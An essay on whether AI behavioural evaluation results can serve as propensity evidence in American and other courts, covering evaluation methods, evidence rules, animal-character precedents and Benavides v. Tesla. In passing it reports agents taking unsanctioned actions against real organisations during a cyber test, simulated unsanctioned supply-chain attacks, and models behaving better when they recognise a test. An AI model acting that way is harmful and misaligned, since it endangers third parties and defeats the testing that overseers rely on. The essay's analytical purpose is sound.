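# AI behavioural evaluations as evidence of a system's propensity to cause harm

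## What does an AI behavioural evaluation claim to show?

An AI behavioural evaluation is a test that puts an AI system in a set situation many times and records what it does. Companies that build large language models run these tests before they release a model, and academic researchers and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) run them too. Evaluators look for behaviour such as lying to a user, helping with a crime, or copying data somewhere it should not go. An AI system consists of the model (the trained program that produces the text), the instructions a firm gives it, the tools and permissions it works with, and the safeguards around it, all running in a given setting. A change to any of these may change the behaviour.

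Evaluation results matter to a court when an AI system may have caused harm and nobody can prove directly what happened. A claimant will want to argue that the system behaved badly in tests and therefore probably behaved badly during the incident. A developer with clean results will want to argue that the system probably behaved well. Lawyers call this propensity evidence, and American courts have long distrusted such evidence about people.

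### How testers run one

A behavioural evaluation starts with a scenario. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) presents 904 scenarios, each of which describes a situation and a simulated user, sets out a conversation, and lists the conduct that counts as a pass or a fail. In one, the user presents a business plan with unsound finances and, when the model points this out, claims experience at a startup accelerator. The model passes if it maintains its criticism and fails if it defers to the user's claimed experience. Human raters scored a sample of 100 scenarios at 4.10 out of 5 for realism. Plausibility scored lowest, at 3.86, partly because some scenarios are deliberate attacks on the model that few ordinary users would attempt.

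Testing an agent, meaning a system that acts through software tools as well as producing text, requires a scenario in which it could do something harmful. The pipeline behind *PropensityBench* (2025) defines a starting state and two successful end states, one reached by proper means and the other by improper means. It adds the agent's duties, a description of the damage that a forbidden tool would cause, and a set of messages that put the agent under pressure. Testers choose how much pressure to apply, and the result depends on that choice. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges a standing criticism of such work, that testers find worrying behaviour because they go looking for it.

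Testers run the same scenario repeatedly because a language model's output usually has a random element, so the outcome can vary. They then have to determine what happened in each run. A simple program can check whether a file left the network, but identifying dishonesty or manipulation takes judgement, and testers increasingly leave that judgement to another model.

Petrova and Burden used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to score each conversation from 1 to 5, with 4 or more as a pass. To check its scores, they had 50 of the conversations each rated by five people. The human and machine scores correlated closely (0.84) and were within a point of each other in 84 per cent of scenarios. When the researchers sorted the scores into pass, borderline and fail, agreement dropped to 70 per cent. People and machine hardly agreed on which particular failings a conversation contained, scoring 0.11 on a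 scale where 1 is a perfect match, so they often reached the same verdict for different reasons. That is acceptable for a researcher ranking models, but a lawyer cross-examining the tester about a single run would use it to challenge the result.

The final result of an evaluation is a rate, the share of runs in which the system showed the behaviour being tested. Petrova and Burden's pass rates ranged from 42.8 per cent for Mistral Large 3 to 90.0 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

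### Four kinds of finding

A capability is what a system can do when someone asks it or makes it try. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step break-in to a corporate network, and the model completed all the steps in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Despite the eight failures, the two successes are enough to show that GPT-5.5 can complete the simulated attack, but they leave open whether it would ever break into a network that nobody had told it to attack.

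Propensity is how often a system, or a person, tends to act in a certain way when able to do so. UK AISI came upon an example by accident in 2026, when it ran a cyber security challenge, meant to test skill, 122 times with AI agents using several models. It found that in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running with its misuse filters off. The pooled rate of about 8 per cent of runs therefore doesn't measure either model's propensity. GPT-5.6 Sol was also tested without a safeguard that the version customers use may have.

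*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference between capability and propensity in formulas adapted from the statistics of human testing. For a capability, the chance of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a is how sharply the chance changes around that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity, a task may require a tendency that is neither too weak nor too strong, so the formula has a lower limit l and an upper limit u: A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)). Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1.

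Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticise single propensity scores because they depend on the mix of situations in the test. They give the example of a system that leans towards red and has to pick whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight lean is enough to make the system choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, the same system chooses correctly. A tester who uses mostly close calls will therefore report a high error rate, while one who uses wide gaps will report almost no errors for the same system. The same problem arises when an error rate is used as evidence in court, because the rate depends on both the system and the test.

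A behavioural profile summarises many results and is meant to describe how a system generally behaves. Petrova and Burden profiled 24 models on 37 behaviours and found that models which did well on one behaviour tended to do well on others, a pattern they compare to the general factor in studies of human intelligence. This gives some support for speaking of a system's general conduct. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, offer materials for building profiles from 28 traits, most with a history in human psychology, such as agreeableness, need for power, narcissism and psychopathy. They chose familiar constructs so that readers could make sense of the results. They caution that their published check tests only the labelling of the items and does not estimate any AI system's propensity.

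An expert indicator is a sign, such as a passage of a model's recorded reasoning or a pattern inside the model, that an expert reads as showing an inclination. It does not measure how often a behaviour occurs. In 2026, Anthropic investigated a set of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models and named "biased reasoning" as one of two problems that recurred across them. That finding is an interpretation, and another expert might read the same record differently. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to the transcripts for its own investigation.

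Developers publish much of this material in a system card, a report on a model's tests and risks. System cards vary in how much they cover capability and propensity. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), for instance, describes several tests of biological knowledge and one assessment of propensity, which concerns honesty.

### An invented case

In an invented case, a firm uses an AI agent that has access to its customers' files. One night, files go to an outside server. Either the agent or an employee sent them, but the logs that would have shown which are lost. The claimant says it was the agent. The claimant's tester ran the agent 400 times and saw 12 unauthorised transfers, while the developer ran it 1,000 times and saw none.

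Both counts could be accurate if the claimant's tester wrote scenarios in which an outside transfer was the easiest way to finish a job, and the developer wrote scenarios that resembled an ordinary working night. The counts would then measure the system's behaviour in different situations.

### Judge, jury and Rule 403

In an American trial, the judge decides questions of law, including which evidence the jury may hear, and the jury decides what happened. In a trial without a jury, the judge does both. Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt (2023), in *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence for Federal Judges*, follow this division, leaving the facts to the trial fact finders and the application of the law to judges. Baker and Hobart (2025), in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the science manual that federal judges consult, would have judges ask whether an AI application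 is "authentic, relevant, reliable, and material to the issue at hand".

Under Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. This is a low bar, and twelve transfers in 400 runs probably clear it, since they show that the agent sometimes sends files out unasked. Relevant evidence is admissible, meaning the jury may consider it, unless another rule, a statute or the Constitution keeps it out. Its weight is how much it counts once the jury has it.

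Lawyers often argue over whether an objection goes to admissibility (whether the jury hears the evidence) or to weight (how much the jury relies on it). The objection that an evaluation ran only 400 trials seems to go to weight, but the objection that it tested a different version of the agent may be serious enough for the judge to exclude the result. If an expert presents the figures, a federal judge must also find the expert's evidence reliable (the Daubert test, now in Rule 702), while some states ask whether a novel method is generally accepted in its field (the Frye test).

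Rule 403 then allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, or of confusing or misleading the jury, "substantially outweighs" its value as proof, a test that favours admission. Prejudice is unfair when the evidence invites the jury to decide on an improper ground, such as fear or disgust. Harm to one side's case is not enough, since all useful evidence does that. The vocabulary of behavioural profiles creates a risk of unfair prejudice. A juror who hears that the agent scored high on "psychopathy" may think of a human psychopath, and nobody has shown that the human meaning carries over to software. A judge could admit the rate of transfers but exclude the label.

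In *State v. Puloka*, a Washington court excluded a video that one side had enhanced with AI. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel (2025), the court objected to the software's "opaque methods" and held that the risk of prejudice outweighed the video's value, because its depiction of events would capture the jury's attention. The ruling is at most an analogy for a test of an AI system's conduct, because it concerned AI output offered as a picture of an event.

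*Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), a commentary on a draft federal rule for machine-generated evidence, raises a related worry. Juries have to judge how reliable the evidence is, and a lawyer can challenge a human expert's credibility, but "how do you impeach a system you know nothing about?" For an evaluation, this question has at least a partial answer, because counsel can cross-examine the tester, ask for the scenarios, and have another expert repeat the runs if the same version of the agent still exists.

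### From the test to the night in question

The claimant argues from the agent's past conduct to a tendency, and from that tendency to what the agent did on the occasion in dispute. In the invented case, the agent made unauthorised transfers in 12 test runs. The claimant infers that it tends to make them, and therefore that the agent, not the employee, sent the files that night.

To infer a tendency from test runs, the claimant must show that the tests resembled the agent's ordinary work closely enough. Baker and colleagues tell judges to ask whether an AI works the same way, and as accurately, in real use as in the lab. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far 12 features of the environment, six strategic and six not, affect a model's unsanctioned behaviour. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, may also change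 what it does.

It is harder to infer from a tendency what the agent did on the night in question. An agent that makes unauthorised transfers 3 per cent of the time refrains 97 per cent of the time, and the tests contain no information about the employee. How much the tests should shift a jury's view depends on numbers that neither tester has supplied. Rule 404 generally forbids inferring what a person did on a particular occasion from their tendencies. *The Case for Abolishing the Civil Character-Evidence Rule* (Goode, 2024) argues for ending that ban in civil cases. Whether the ban applies to machines is a separate question.

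### Five uses of one result

Only a party trying to prove that the agent sent the files needs all three steps. The same 12 transfers can be used for other purposes, and the objections depend on the purpose.

If the claimant argues that the agent is defective, the tendency is itself what the claimant must prove to establish the defect. A defect here means roughly that the agent's design carries a risk that a reasonable alternative would have reduced. The claimant must also prove that the defect caused this loss, which it did not if the employee sent the files.

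Notice is what a company knew or should have known about a danger before the harm. To show notice, a result must have reached the developer before the harm, but it need not be correct, as long as it would have led a sensible developer to investigate. On 28 September 2026, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. A developer could hardly deny notice of a published finding like this. If the claimant's tester ran the 400 trials after the night in question, the results cannot show what the developer knew beforehand. At most, they suggest what a better test would have found.

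A regulator, or a claimant who asks a court to order an agent switched off, cares about future danger. Using an evaluation for this purpose depends on the agent having a harmful tendency and remaining much as it was when tested, but doesn't require a finding about any particular incident. Low rates of misbehaviour matter more here, because an agent that misbehaves once in a thousand runs is a serious concern if it runs a thousand times a day.

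The developer will offer its 1,000 clean runs to show that the agent is safe. Developers and researchers have warned against reading too much into such results. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. Refusals can also produce clean runs. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models for sabotage of safety research and confirmed no instance of it, but two of the models frequently refused to engage with some of the work, which left them little chance to sabotage it.

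The claim that an agent is generally safe is still weaker than the claim that it did not do a particular act. If the developer's lawyer tells the jury that the agent made no transfers in 1,000 runs and so cannot have sent these files, the lawyer is making the claimant's three-step argument in reverse and must defend each step.

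## Does the bar on propensity evidence cover an AI system?

The American bar on propensity evidence is a rule about persons. Under *Rule 404. Character Evidence; Crimes or Other Acts*, a party may not use "a person's character or character trait" to prove that "on a particular occasion the person acted in accordance with" it. Nor may a party use "any other crime, wrong, or act" to prove a person's character and then argue from that character to what the person did this time (current wording, quoted in Simon-Kerr (2023), *A New Baseline for Character Evidence*). Lawyers call evidence offered for this purpose character evidence.

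An AI system is not a person in the ordinary meaning of the word, so Rule 404, on its face, does not stop the claimant in the invented case from arguing that the agent sent files out in 12 of 400 test runs and so probably sent them that night. The neighbouring Rule 406, on habit, supports this reading. It covers "a person's habit or an organization's routine practice", so the drafters named something other than a human being when they wanted to include it. Tennessee Courts' *Rule 406* also covers the habit of "an animal", and a rule could include machines in the same way.

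Federal judges have little room to extend the bar to anything that behaves enough like a person, though one can argue that they should because the drafters of the 1960s and 1970s never considered a machine that lies or disobeys. *Recognizing Character* (Anderson 2012), a study of what counts as character evidence, treats the federal rules as a statute that judges must interpret like any other, and cites the Supreme Court's remark that in principle "no common law of evidence remains" under them. A federal judge who feared the effect of the 12 transfers on a jury would have to turn to Rule 403, which, unlike Rule 404, favours letting evidence in.

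### The wording in England, Australia and Canada

England's statutory bar on propensity evidence applies to criminal trials. Section 98 of the *Criminal Justice Act 2003* defines evidence of a person's "bad character" as evidence of, "or of a disposition towards, misconduct on his part". The Act's official notes explain misconduct as an offence or "other reprehensible behaviour". A machine cannot commit an offence, and its output could be called reprehensible only figuratively. The Act also abolished the common-law rules on admitting this kind of evidence, so an English judge has no older doctrine to extend to AI systems. The definition was still in force when Rao (2025) set it out in *A Practical Guide to Bad Character Evidence for Criminal Practitioners*.

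Australia's rule would fit AI test results much better if it were not also limited to persons. Section 97 of the New South Wales *Evidence Act 1995* (AustLII, 1995) restricts evidence of "a tendency that a person has or had" when a party offers it to prove a tendency to act in a particular way. The section applies "whether because of the person's character or otherwise", so a court does not have to decide whether the tendency reflects on anyone's morals. It applies in both civil and criminal cases, according to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Tendency evidence*.

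Even if section 97 covered AI agents, a claimant could still use the test results by giving written notice in advance and persuading the judge that they had significant value as proof. The section also does not apply where the tendency is itself a fact in issue (Judicial Commission of New South Wales, *Tendency and coincidence*), so it would not restrict a claimant who alleged that the agent was defective because it tended to leak files.

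In Canada the bar comes mostly from case law. *R. v. Graham*, an Ontario appeal ruling reproduced in *Similar Fact Evidence* (2015), treats evidence of an accused's general disposition as "presumptively inadmissible" because it risks moral prejudice, where the jury convicts someone for being a bad person, and reasoning prejudice, where past misconduct distracts the jury from the charge. The ruling relies on the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Handy* (2002).

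A Canadian judge would have no statutory phrase to interpret and would have to ask whether those dangers arise with an AI system. The rule as judges have stated it protects an accused, which an AI system cannot be. The part of *Handy* most likely to apply to AI systems is its account of what gives such evidence its value. In *R. v. Cole*, a 2021 ruling excerpted in *Keeping Up Is Hard to Do*, the Ontario court repeats that this value depends mainly on the connection between the other acts and the issue the evidence is meant to prove.

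### Dogs and sheep

The closest precedents concern animals. In *Broderick v. Higginson* (1897), the highest court of Massachusetts held that a plaintiff could prove that a dog attacked a passing team of horses by showing that it habitually attacked passing teams. Justice Knowlton reasoned that an animal will probably act as it usually acts "under like circumstances". Witnesses could prove the habit by describing particular attacks they had seen.

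A Vermont case from the following year is closer to AI testing. A town sued two men whose dogs had allegedly killed sheep, and the owners called witnesses who had seen the dogs among sheep and not attacking them. In *Town of Dover v. Winchester*, Taft approved this evidence of good behaviour, whether it dated from before or after the killing and whether or not the owners had been present. To rebut it, the town offered a witness who would have said that sheep-killing dogs leave their owner's flock alone and kill elsewhere. The trial judge refused to hear him, and the Vermont Supreme Court held that this was an error. A claimant could answer a developer's 1,000 clean runs with similar evidence that models sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it.

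The form of proof also differs between animals and people. Where American law lets a party use a person's character to suggest what the person did, witnesses generally have to give an opinion or report a reputation. McGhee (1952) wrote in *Torres v. Rosenbaum*, a New Mexico dog-bite case, that specific incidents may also prove an animal's character. On that approach, the claimant's tester could show the jury each of the 12 transfers as well as give an opinion that the agent was unreliable.

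In *Brown v. Eberly* (2002), a federal court in Pennsylvania considered whether Rule 404 bars evidence of an animal's character. A couple sued a police officer for shooting their Rottweiler. The officer claimed that the dog had lunged at him, and the couple wanted to prove that she was friendly. The officer objected that this was character evidence. The judge found no ruling on the point from Pennsylvania or from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for that region. He noted that the highest courts of Oklahoma, Iowa and Rhode Island had admitted such evidence, and he refused to exclude the couple's evidence. The decision carries limited weight because it comes from one trial judge who did not discuss the word "person".

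The same judge did exclude evidence that attributed human qualities to the dog, including a picture of Immi and a child on a couch with the caption "we're best buddies". His ruling gives some support for keeping a label such as "psychopathy" from a jury.

The analogy with animals is weak where it relies on jurors' own experience. Knowlton called it "a familiar fact" that animals keep to their habits, and jurors in 1897 had lived around dogs and horses. Few jurors have comparable experience of AI agents, so a court should rely on evidence, not common knowledge, to decide whether an agent that misbehaves in one setting will misbehave in another.

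### Is a model family like a breed?

The couple in *Brown v. Eberly* also planned to call an expert, Andrew Bensing, to testify about the behaviour of female Rottweilers in general and Immi in particular. The judge rejected the objection that this was character evidence and held that testimony about Immi's own past behaviour was admissible. He left whether Bensing's testimony fitted the facts of the case to a separate hearing under the Daubert test.

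The Vermont court had been stricter about reasoning from one dog to another. The owners in *Dover* had shown that sheep in a pasture a mile away had died of similar bites, and asked the jury to infer that other dogs had killed the town's sheep too. Taft held that the jury should not have heard this evidence. The owners could prove that other dogs killed the sheep in dispute, but similar bites were not enough to connect the two killings.

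The closest AI equivalent of a breed is a model family, a series of models that one developer builds by related methods and releases under one name. But models in the same family can behave very differently. For example, UK AISI's simulations of supply-chain attacks show that a court would have underestimated GPT-6 Astra if it had judged the model by its predecessors. At best, evidence about a family supports the claim that a problem was worth looking for in the next model.

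The comparison with dog breeds understates the value of test results to a claimant. Copies of the same model version are identical, so a test of one is much better evidence about another than one Rottweiler's behaviour is about its littermate's. Changing the instructions or tools is more like moving the same dog to another farm. A lawyer who offers test results therefore needs to establish whether they come from the same version or a related one, and how closely the test conditions matched those of the incident. In product cases, American courts address the second point by requiring substantial similarity between the test and the disputed event.

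### The reasons for the bar

Anderson gives two main reasons for keeping character evidence from juries. Jurors may give it more weight than it deserves, and they may punish a defendant for being a bad person whether or not the defendant did the act. Simon-Kerr adds the burden of litigating the past and a moral reason, which she takes from the legal scholar David Leonard.

The psychological research that Anderson reviews suggests that jurors give character too much weight. A person's behaviour on one occasion correlates with their behaviour on another at about 0.30 at best, where 1 is perfect prediction. Impressions from unstructured job interviews mostly correlate with later behaviour at under 0.10, yet people trust them. People also weigh a bad trait more heavily than an equally strong good one, and several studies found that instructions to jurors do not fix the problem. These studies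 are about how people judge people, but jurors who hear that an AI agent "deceived" its testers may well infer a whole personality from that one word, since the agent talks like a person.

This danger also exists with an AI system, but the propensity evidence can have much more probative value. Most psychologists now hold that a trait predicts behaviour only in combination with a situation. Predictions improve when the earlier observations are numerous, recent and made in situations like the present one. Courts rarely know that much about a human defendant, whose record may consist of two convictions ten years apart. A tester can put an AI agent through the same situation 400 times in a week. The results are more informative to a jury than a criminal record would be, provided the tested situation resembles the one at issue; if it doesn't, the repetition only makes a misleading number look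 precise.

*Punishment.* In *Michelson v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court warned that character evidence may lead a jury to "prejudge one with a bad general record". A jury cannot punish a program, but its verdict still falls on somebody, usually the developer or the firm that used the agent. Jurors who find the agent sinister might make its developer pay for a theft that the employee committed. A dog's owner runs the same risk when neighbours testify that the dog bites, and courts have admitted that testimony for more than a century. For AI, the risk looks like a matter for Rule 403.

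Leonard, as quoted by Simon-Kerr, says the bar on propensity evidence expresses "a substantive value about how people should behave in relation to each other". A natural way to spell out that value is that people can reform, and a court that infers today's theft from an old one denies them the chance. This reason for the bar doesn't cover an AI system, because nobody owes software a chance to reform.

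Evaluation results can also go out of date quickly. People's traits shift over years, but a developer can retrain a model or rewrite its instructions in days, so a result from March may reveal little about the agent that ran in June. The developer can make that argument without Rule 404. Rule 407 separately protects its interest in repairing the agent by barring the use of later safety measures to prove negligence or a defect. The committee that drafted the rule explained, in notes printed in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2011), that it did not want to discourage people from making things safer.

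Simon-Kerr cites the fear that courts would become "hopelessly entangled in the details of the parties' past lives". Behavioural evaluations may entangle courts even more, because each side can dispute every scenario, instruction and score. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence that would waste time, so this concern does not require a separate ban.

Of the four reasons, the fear of giving too much weight to past conduct applies to AI almost unchanged. The concern about punishment applies less strongly, with the developer in the place of the accused. The right to a fresh start does not apply, and many people consider it the strongest argument for a flat ban on character evidence instead of a balancing test.

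### Character as a moral judgement

A judge who decided that "person" could include a machine would still have to decide whether test results show character, a word that the federal rules leave undefined. Anderson proposes that evidence counts as character evidence only if it involves both propensity and morality. If the drafters had meant every propensity, the word "character" would add nothing to Rule 404, and they treated habit separately in Rule 406, which shows that they recognised other kinds of propensity. Courts have declined to treat intelligence, forgetfulness or a poor ability to express oneself as character traits, although each makes some conduct more likely.

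On this account, a 3 per cent rate of unauthorised transfers is like forgetfulness, in that it describes what the agent does but is not a moral judgement of the agent. Anderson understands morality as a set of duties that one owes to oneself and others, and most people think a program has no such duties.

Anderson, however, would have the judge assess prejudice from the standpoint of the local jury, and jurors may blame a machine whatever philosophers think. If they do, the same 12 transfers would be ordinary propensity evidence when the tester reports them as a rate, but close to character evidence when they appear in a behavioural profile as "dishonesty". Profiles built on traits from human psychology, such as those in the battery by Romero and colleagues, encourage people to see the results in this second way.

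Some scholars reject the moral component of character altogether, and the history of the rules gives them some support. A model code of the 1940s defined character to include traits of "care or skill and their opposites". The federal drafting committee, in its notes on how to prove character, mentioned the incompetent driver as a case where "nonmoral considerations crop up". If these scholars are right, almost any behavioural profile would be character evidence, and AI systems would fall outside the ban only because it applies to a "person".

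*Evidence of Character, Habit, and "Similar Acts" in Wisconsin Civil Litigation* (Blinka, 1989) suggests that character may be little more than our tendency to generalise about other people. If character consists of the labels that observers apply, then a machine that attracts those labels has as much character as anyone. A claimant is therefore on safer ground arguing that the bar applies only to a "person" than arguing that machines have no character.

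### When the evidence is really about the developer

Suppose the claimant's lawyer tells the jury that the developer ignored bad test results on three earlier products and so must have ignored them on this one. The lawyer is asking the jury to infer the company's conduct from its past conduct, and the ban applies if a company is a "person".

The federal text is ambiguous about whether "person" means only a human being. Rule 406 lists an organization separately from a person, which suggests that it does. But the committee's notes describe the "routine practice of an organization" as a group's equivalent of habit, so the drafters may have used "organization" only to suit that phrase. Anderson, looking for the ordinary meaning of character, quotes a 1973 dictionary that attributes character to "a person, group, or nation". Simon-Kerr complains that the character rules make it harder to prove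 serial misconduct by discriminatory employers, which suggests that the rules protect some employers in practice.

Litigants in Australia have argued over tendency evidence about a company's conduct. The appeal in the Federal Court of Australia's *Jacara Pty Ltd v Perpetual Trustees WA Ltd* (2000) depended partly on whether alleged representations to other prospective tenants of a company's shopping centre were tendency evidence under section 97. In an American case, a developer would be sensible to claim the protection of Rule 404, and a claimant would be unwise to assume that the rule doesn't apply.

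Much then depends on what the claimant wants the jury to infer. The tendency belongs to the product if the argument is that the agent tends to send files out and therefore sent these, but to the company if the argument is that the developer tends to cut corners and therefore cut them here. A test of the agent does not become evidence of the developer's character just because the agent behaves as it does as a result of the developer's choices, since that is true of every product. A defence lawyer will still try to treat the two tendencies as one on that ground.

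Even if Rule 404 does protect companies, it still allows evidence of other acts to prove such things as knowledge, intent or absence of mistake. A claimant could use an earlier leak to show that the developer knew agents of this kind sent files out, as long as the claimant's lawyer did not also argue that a company which had been careless once was careless again.

### When a human defendant blames the agent

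The employee in the invented case might be prosecuted for taking the files and reply that the agent took them. If the employee instead blamed a colleague with a history of theft, Rule 404 would restrict the use of that history as evidence, because the colleague is a person. In England, the employee would have to satisfy section 100 of the 2003 Act, which Hannibal and Mountford's *Bad Character Evidence* lists as the provision on the bad character of people other than the defendant. Read literally, neither provision applies when the suspect is software.

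This makes the civil trial lopsided as well. The jury could hear that the agent made 12 unauthorised transfers in testing, while Rule 404 would generally keep out evidence that the employee had stolen files from a previous firm. Jurors would know the record of only one suspect, and would probably lean towards blaming the agent. A judge might take this into account under Rule 403, since evidence about one suspect can mislead when the law excludes the matching evidence about the other. In a criminal trial, a defendant can offer evidence of a relevant good trait, such as honesty, which the prosecutor may then rebut, but these exceptions do not extend to civil cases.

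*Dover* suggests a limit on this defence. The employee may prove that this agent took these files, but a list of data leaks by other companies' agents would resemble the evidence about the sheep in the other pasture.

An agent's conduct can also be a person's own conduct. If the employee had earlier instructed the agent to copy a client list from another firm, evidence of that episode would be evidence of the employee's past act, with the agent as the tool. Rule 404 would then apply in full, including the prosecutor's duty to give notice of how the evidence will be used.

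### Legal personhood

A legislature could make AI systems legal persons for some purposes, such as owning property or being sued, but that would not settle whether they are persons under Rule 404. Companies have long been legal persons, and the text of the evidence rules still leaves open whether Rule 404 covers them.

Whether the bar should cover an AI system would depend more on the reasons for the bar than on how the system is labelled. If the system were itself the defendant and could lose its own assets, a jury might want to punish it, so that argument for exclusion would regain much of its force. The fresh-start argument would apply again only if people came to think that such a system could reform in a sense that deserved respect. Intermediate positions are also possible. In *On Redefining The Boundaries of Animal Ownership*, Duckler (2004) argued that the law should recognise how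 animals differ from other personal property, and saw evidence of their character and propensities as part of that development.

### Habit

Rule 406 is the main way propensity evidence about people openly enters civil trials. It admits a person's habit, or an organization's routine practice, as proof of conduct on a particular occasion, without corroboration or an eyewitness. The committee's notes, borrowing from the evidence scholar McCormick, describe habit as a "regular response to a repeated specific situation", such as always taking a certain staircase two steps at a time. Character is a more general disposition, such as being careful. The committee identified adequate sampling and uniform response as the key factors but declined to set a numerical standard. In one case it cited, four earlier flights helped to show that a dead man had been piloting the plane, not riding as a passenger.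 In another, a court refused to treat religious observance as a habit because a voluntary practice lacks "invariable regularity".

Federal Rule 406, on habit and routine practice, does not mention machines, so it neither admits nor excludes an agent's regular behaviour. If Rule 404's bar on propensity evidence covers only persons, a claimant does not need Rule 406, but might still want to use it, because a judge who accepts that a pattern amounts to habit has accepted that it is strong proof. A claimant could try to bring an agent within Rule 406 through the firm that runs it. If a company has an agent process its customers' files every night, what the agent regularly does with them is arguably part of the company's routine practice.

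Some model behaviour would fit the definition of habit well. Suppose the agent sends its files to the same outside address in 395 of 400 runs in which the usual server is down. The situation is specific, the sample is large and the response is nearly uniform, so the evidence would matter a great deal if the server was down on the night in question. In the tests that produced 12 transfers in 400 runs, however, the agent's regular response was to leave the files where they were. If anything in those tests amounts to habit, it favours the developer.

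A behavioural profile is even further from habit, because it averages over many situations to describe a general disposition, which is what McCormick meant by character. Blinka warns that in civil cases lawyers often get around the ban by "parading character evidence in the guise of habit evidence". A tester's claim that a system is "habitually deceptive" deserves the same suspicion, and it is useful to ask which situation the tester repeated, how many times, and how often the system gave the same response.

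## When may a system's other incidents and test results be used?

Even if Rule 404 does not apply to AI systems, a claimant cannot put an agent's whole history before an American jury. In product cases, a party who wants to tell jurors about another accident must first show the judge that it was substantially similar to the one in dispute, meaning alike enough in relevant ways to support an inference from one to the other. This rule would apply to an agent's past incidents. Judges apply a parallel rule to experiments that a party runs outside court, and that rule would apply to the agent's behavioural evaluations.

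Federal courts in Florida follow the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for that region. It requires the party offering evidence of another accident to show that the accident was substantially similar and not too remote in time, and that its value as proof outweighs any prejudice or confusion. Although Rule 403 generally favours admitting evidence, judges start out suspicious of evidence about other accidents, because jurors who hear that a product has failed before may stop asking whether it failed this time.

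How much similarity is enough depends on what the party wants to prove. Suppose a car catches fire and the owner blames a leaking fuel line. If the owner uses another fire as proof of the leak, the two cars must have much the same fuel line and the other fire must have a known cause. If the owner wants to prove only that the manufacturer knew of the danger, earlier complaints about a smell of petrol may be enough, even if none of those cars burned. The rule is looser for proving knowledge because a company can learn of a danger from events that differ in many details from the later accident.

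### Three crashes in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and looked down for it with his foot on the accelerator. The car left the road and hit a parked SUV, which struck a couple, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon's estate sued Tesla in a Florida state court. Tesla moved the case to the federal court in Miami, which later joined it with Angulo's separate suit. The claims that reached trial were that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn of its limits.

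The plaintiffs wanted the jury to hear about other Autopilot crashes, and Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to exclude them all. She decided that she knew too little about them to rule. She told the plaintiffs to supply eight things for each crash:

1. the year and model of the car
2. the date
3. any differences between its Autopilot and McGee's
4. whether Autopilot was on
5. the type of collision
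6. the alleged defect
7. a way of proving the crash without hearsay (roughly, second-hand statements offered as true)
8. any other facts that would help her compare the two crashes.

The plaintiffs gave details of three crashes. In the Brown crash of 2016, the driver of a 2015 Model S relied on Autopilot for too long. In Kanagawa, Japan, a Model X was following a slower vehicle, which moved aside to pass an obstruction. The Tesla then sped up, and according to the plaintiffs its sensors missed a stationary vehicle, a motorcycle and pedestrians. In the Banner crash, a few months before McGee's, a Model 3 travelling at 68 miles per hour hit a lorry crossing a highway, about ten seconds after the driver engaged Autopilot.

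Tesla replied that none of the other drivers had been pressing the accelerator, reaching for a dropped object or holding the wheel, and that none had hit a vehicle parked side-on off the road. It also listed differences in model year, hardware, software and traffic. The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida admitted evidence of all three crashes in its *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (2025), issued on 13 July, the day before the trial. Bloom held that the differences affected the weight of the evidence, not its admissibility.

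She reached that result by comparing each difference with what the plaintiffs were trying to prove. They said Autopilot let drivers stop paying attention. One of the other drivers had been watching a film, one was asleep and one was distracted for an unknown reason, so the crashes tended to show that Tesla knew its monitoring did not keep drivers alert. It did not matter that McGee was distracted by a phone. Tesla had a better point about the accelerator, because pressing it may have switched off the automatic braking. But on Tesla's own account the accelerator affected only the braking, and the plaintiffs alleged other defects, including that Autopilot worked on roads it was not designed for.

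Bloom gave little weight to the differences in software and hardware because Tesla had not explained why they mattered. The party offering the evidence must prove similarity, but an opponent who merely lists differences may still fail to keep the evidence out. An AI developer who objects that an earlier incident involved a previous version of its model should expect the judge to ask what changed and how the change affects the behaviour in question.

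### The other 229 crashes

The plaintiffs also offered 229 crashes in bulk. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, had analysed 211 frontal collisions, and Tesla had acknowledged another 18 accidents in its formal pretrial answers. (Tesla counted eight in its later court papers.) The plaintiffs argued that in every crash Autopilot was on, the driver was not paying enough attention and the car failed to avoid the collision. Bloom excluded them all in her first order. She did not know the car models, when the crashes happened relative to McGee's, what had changed in Autopilot or what each car had hit, so she could not tell whether those facts made a difference.

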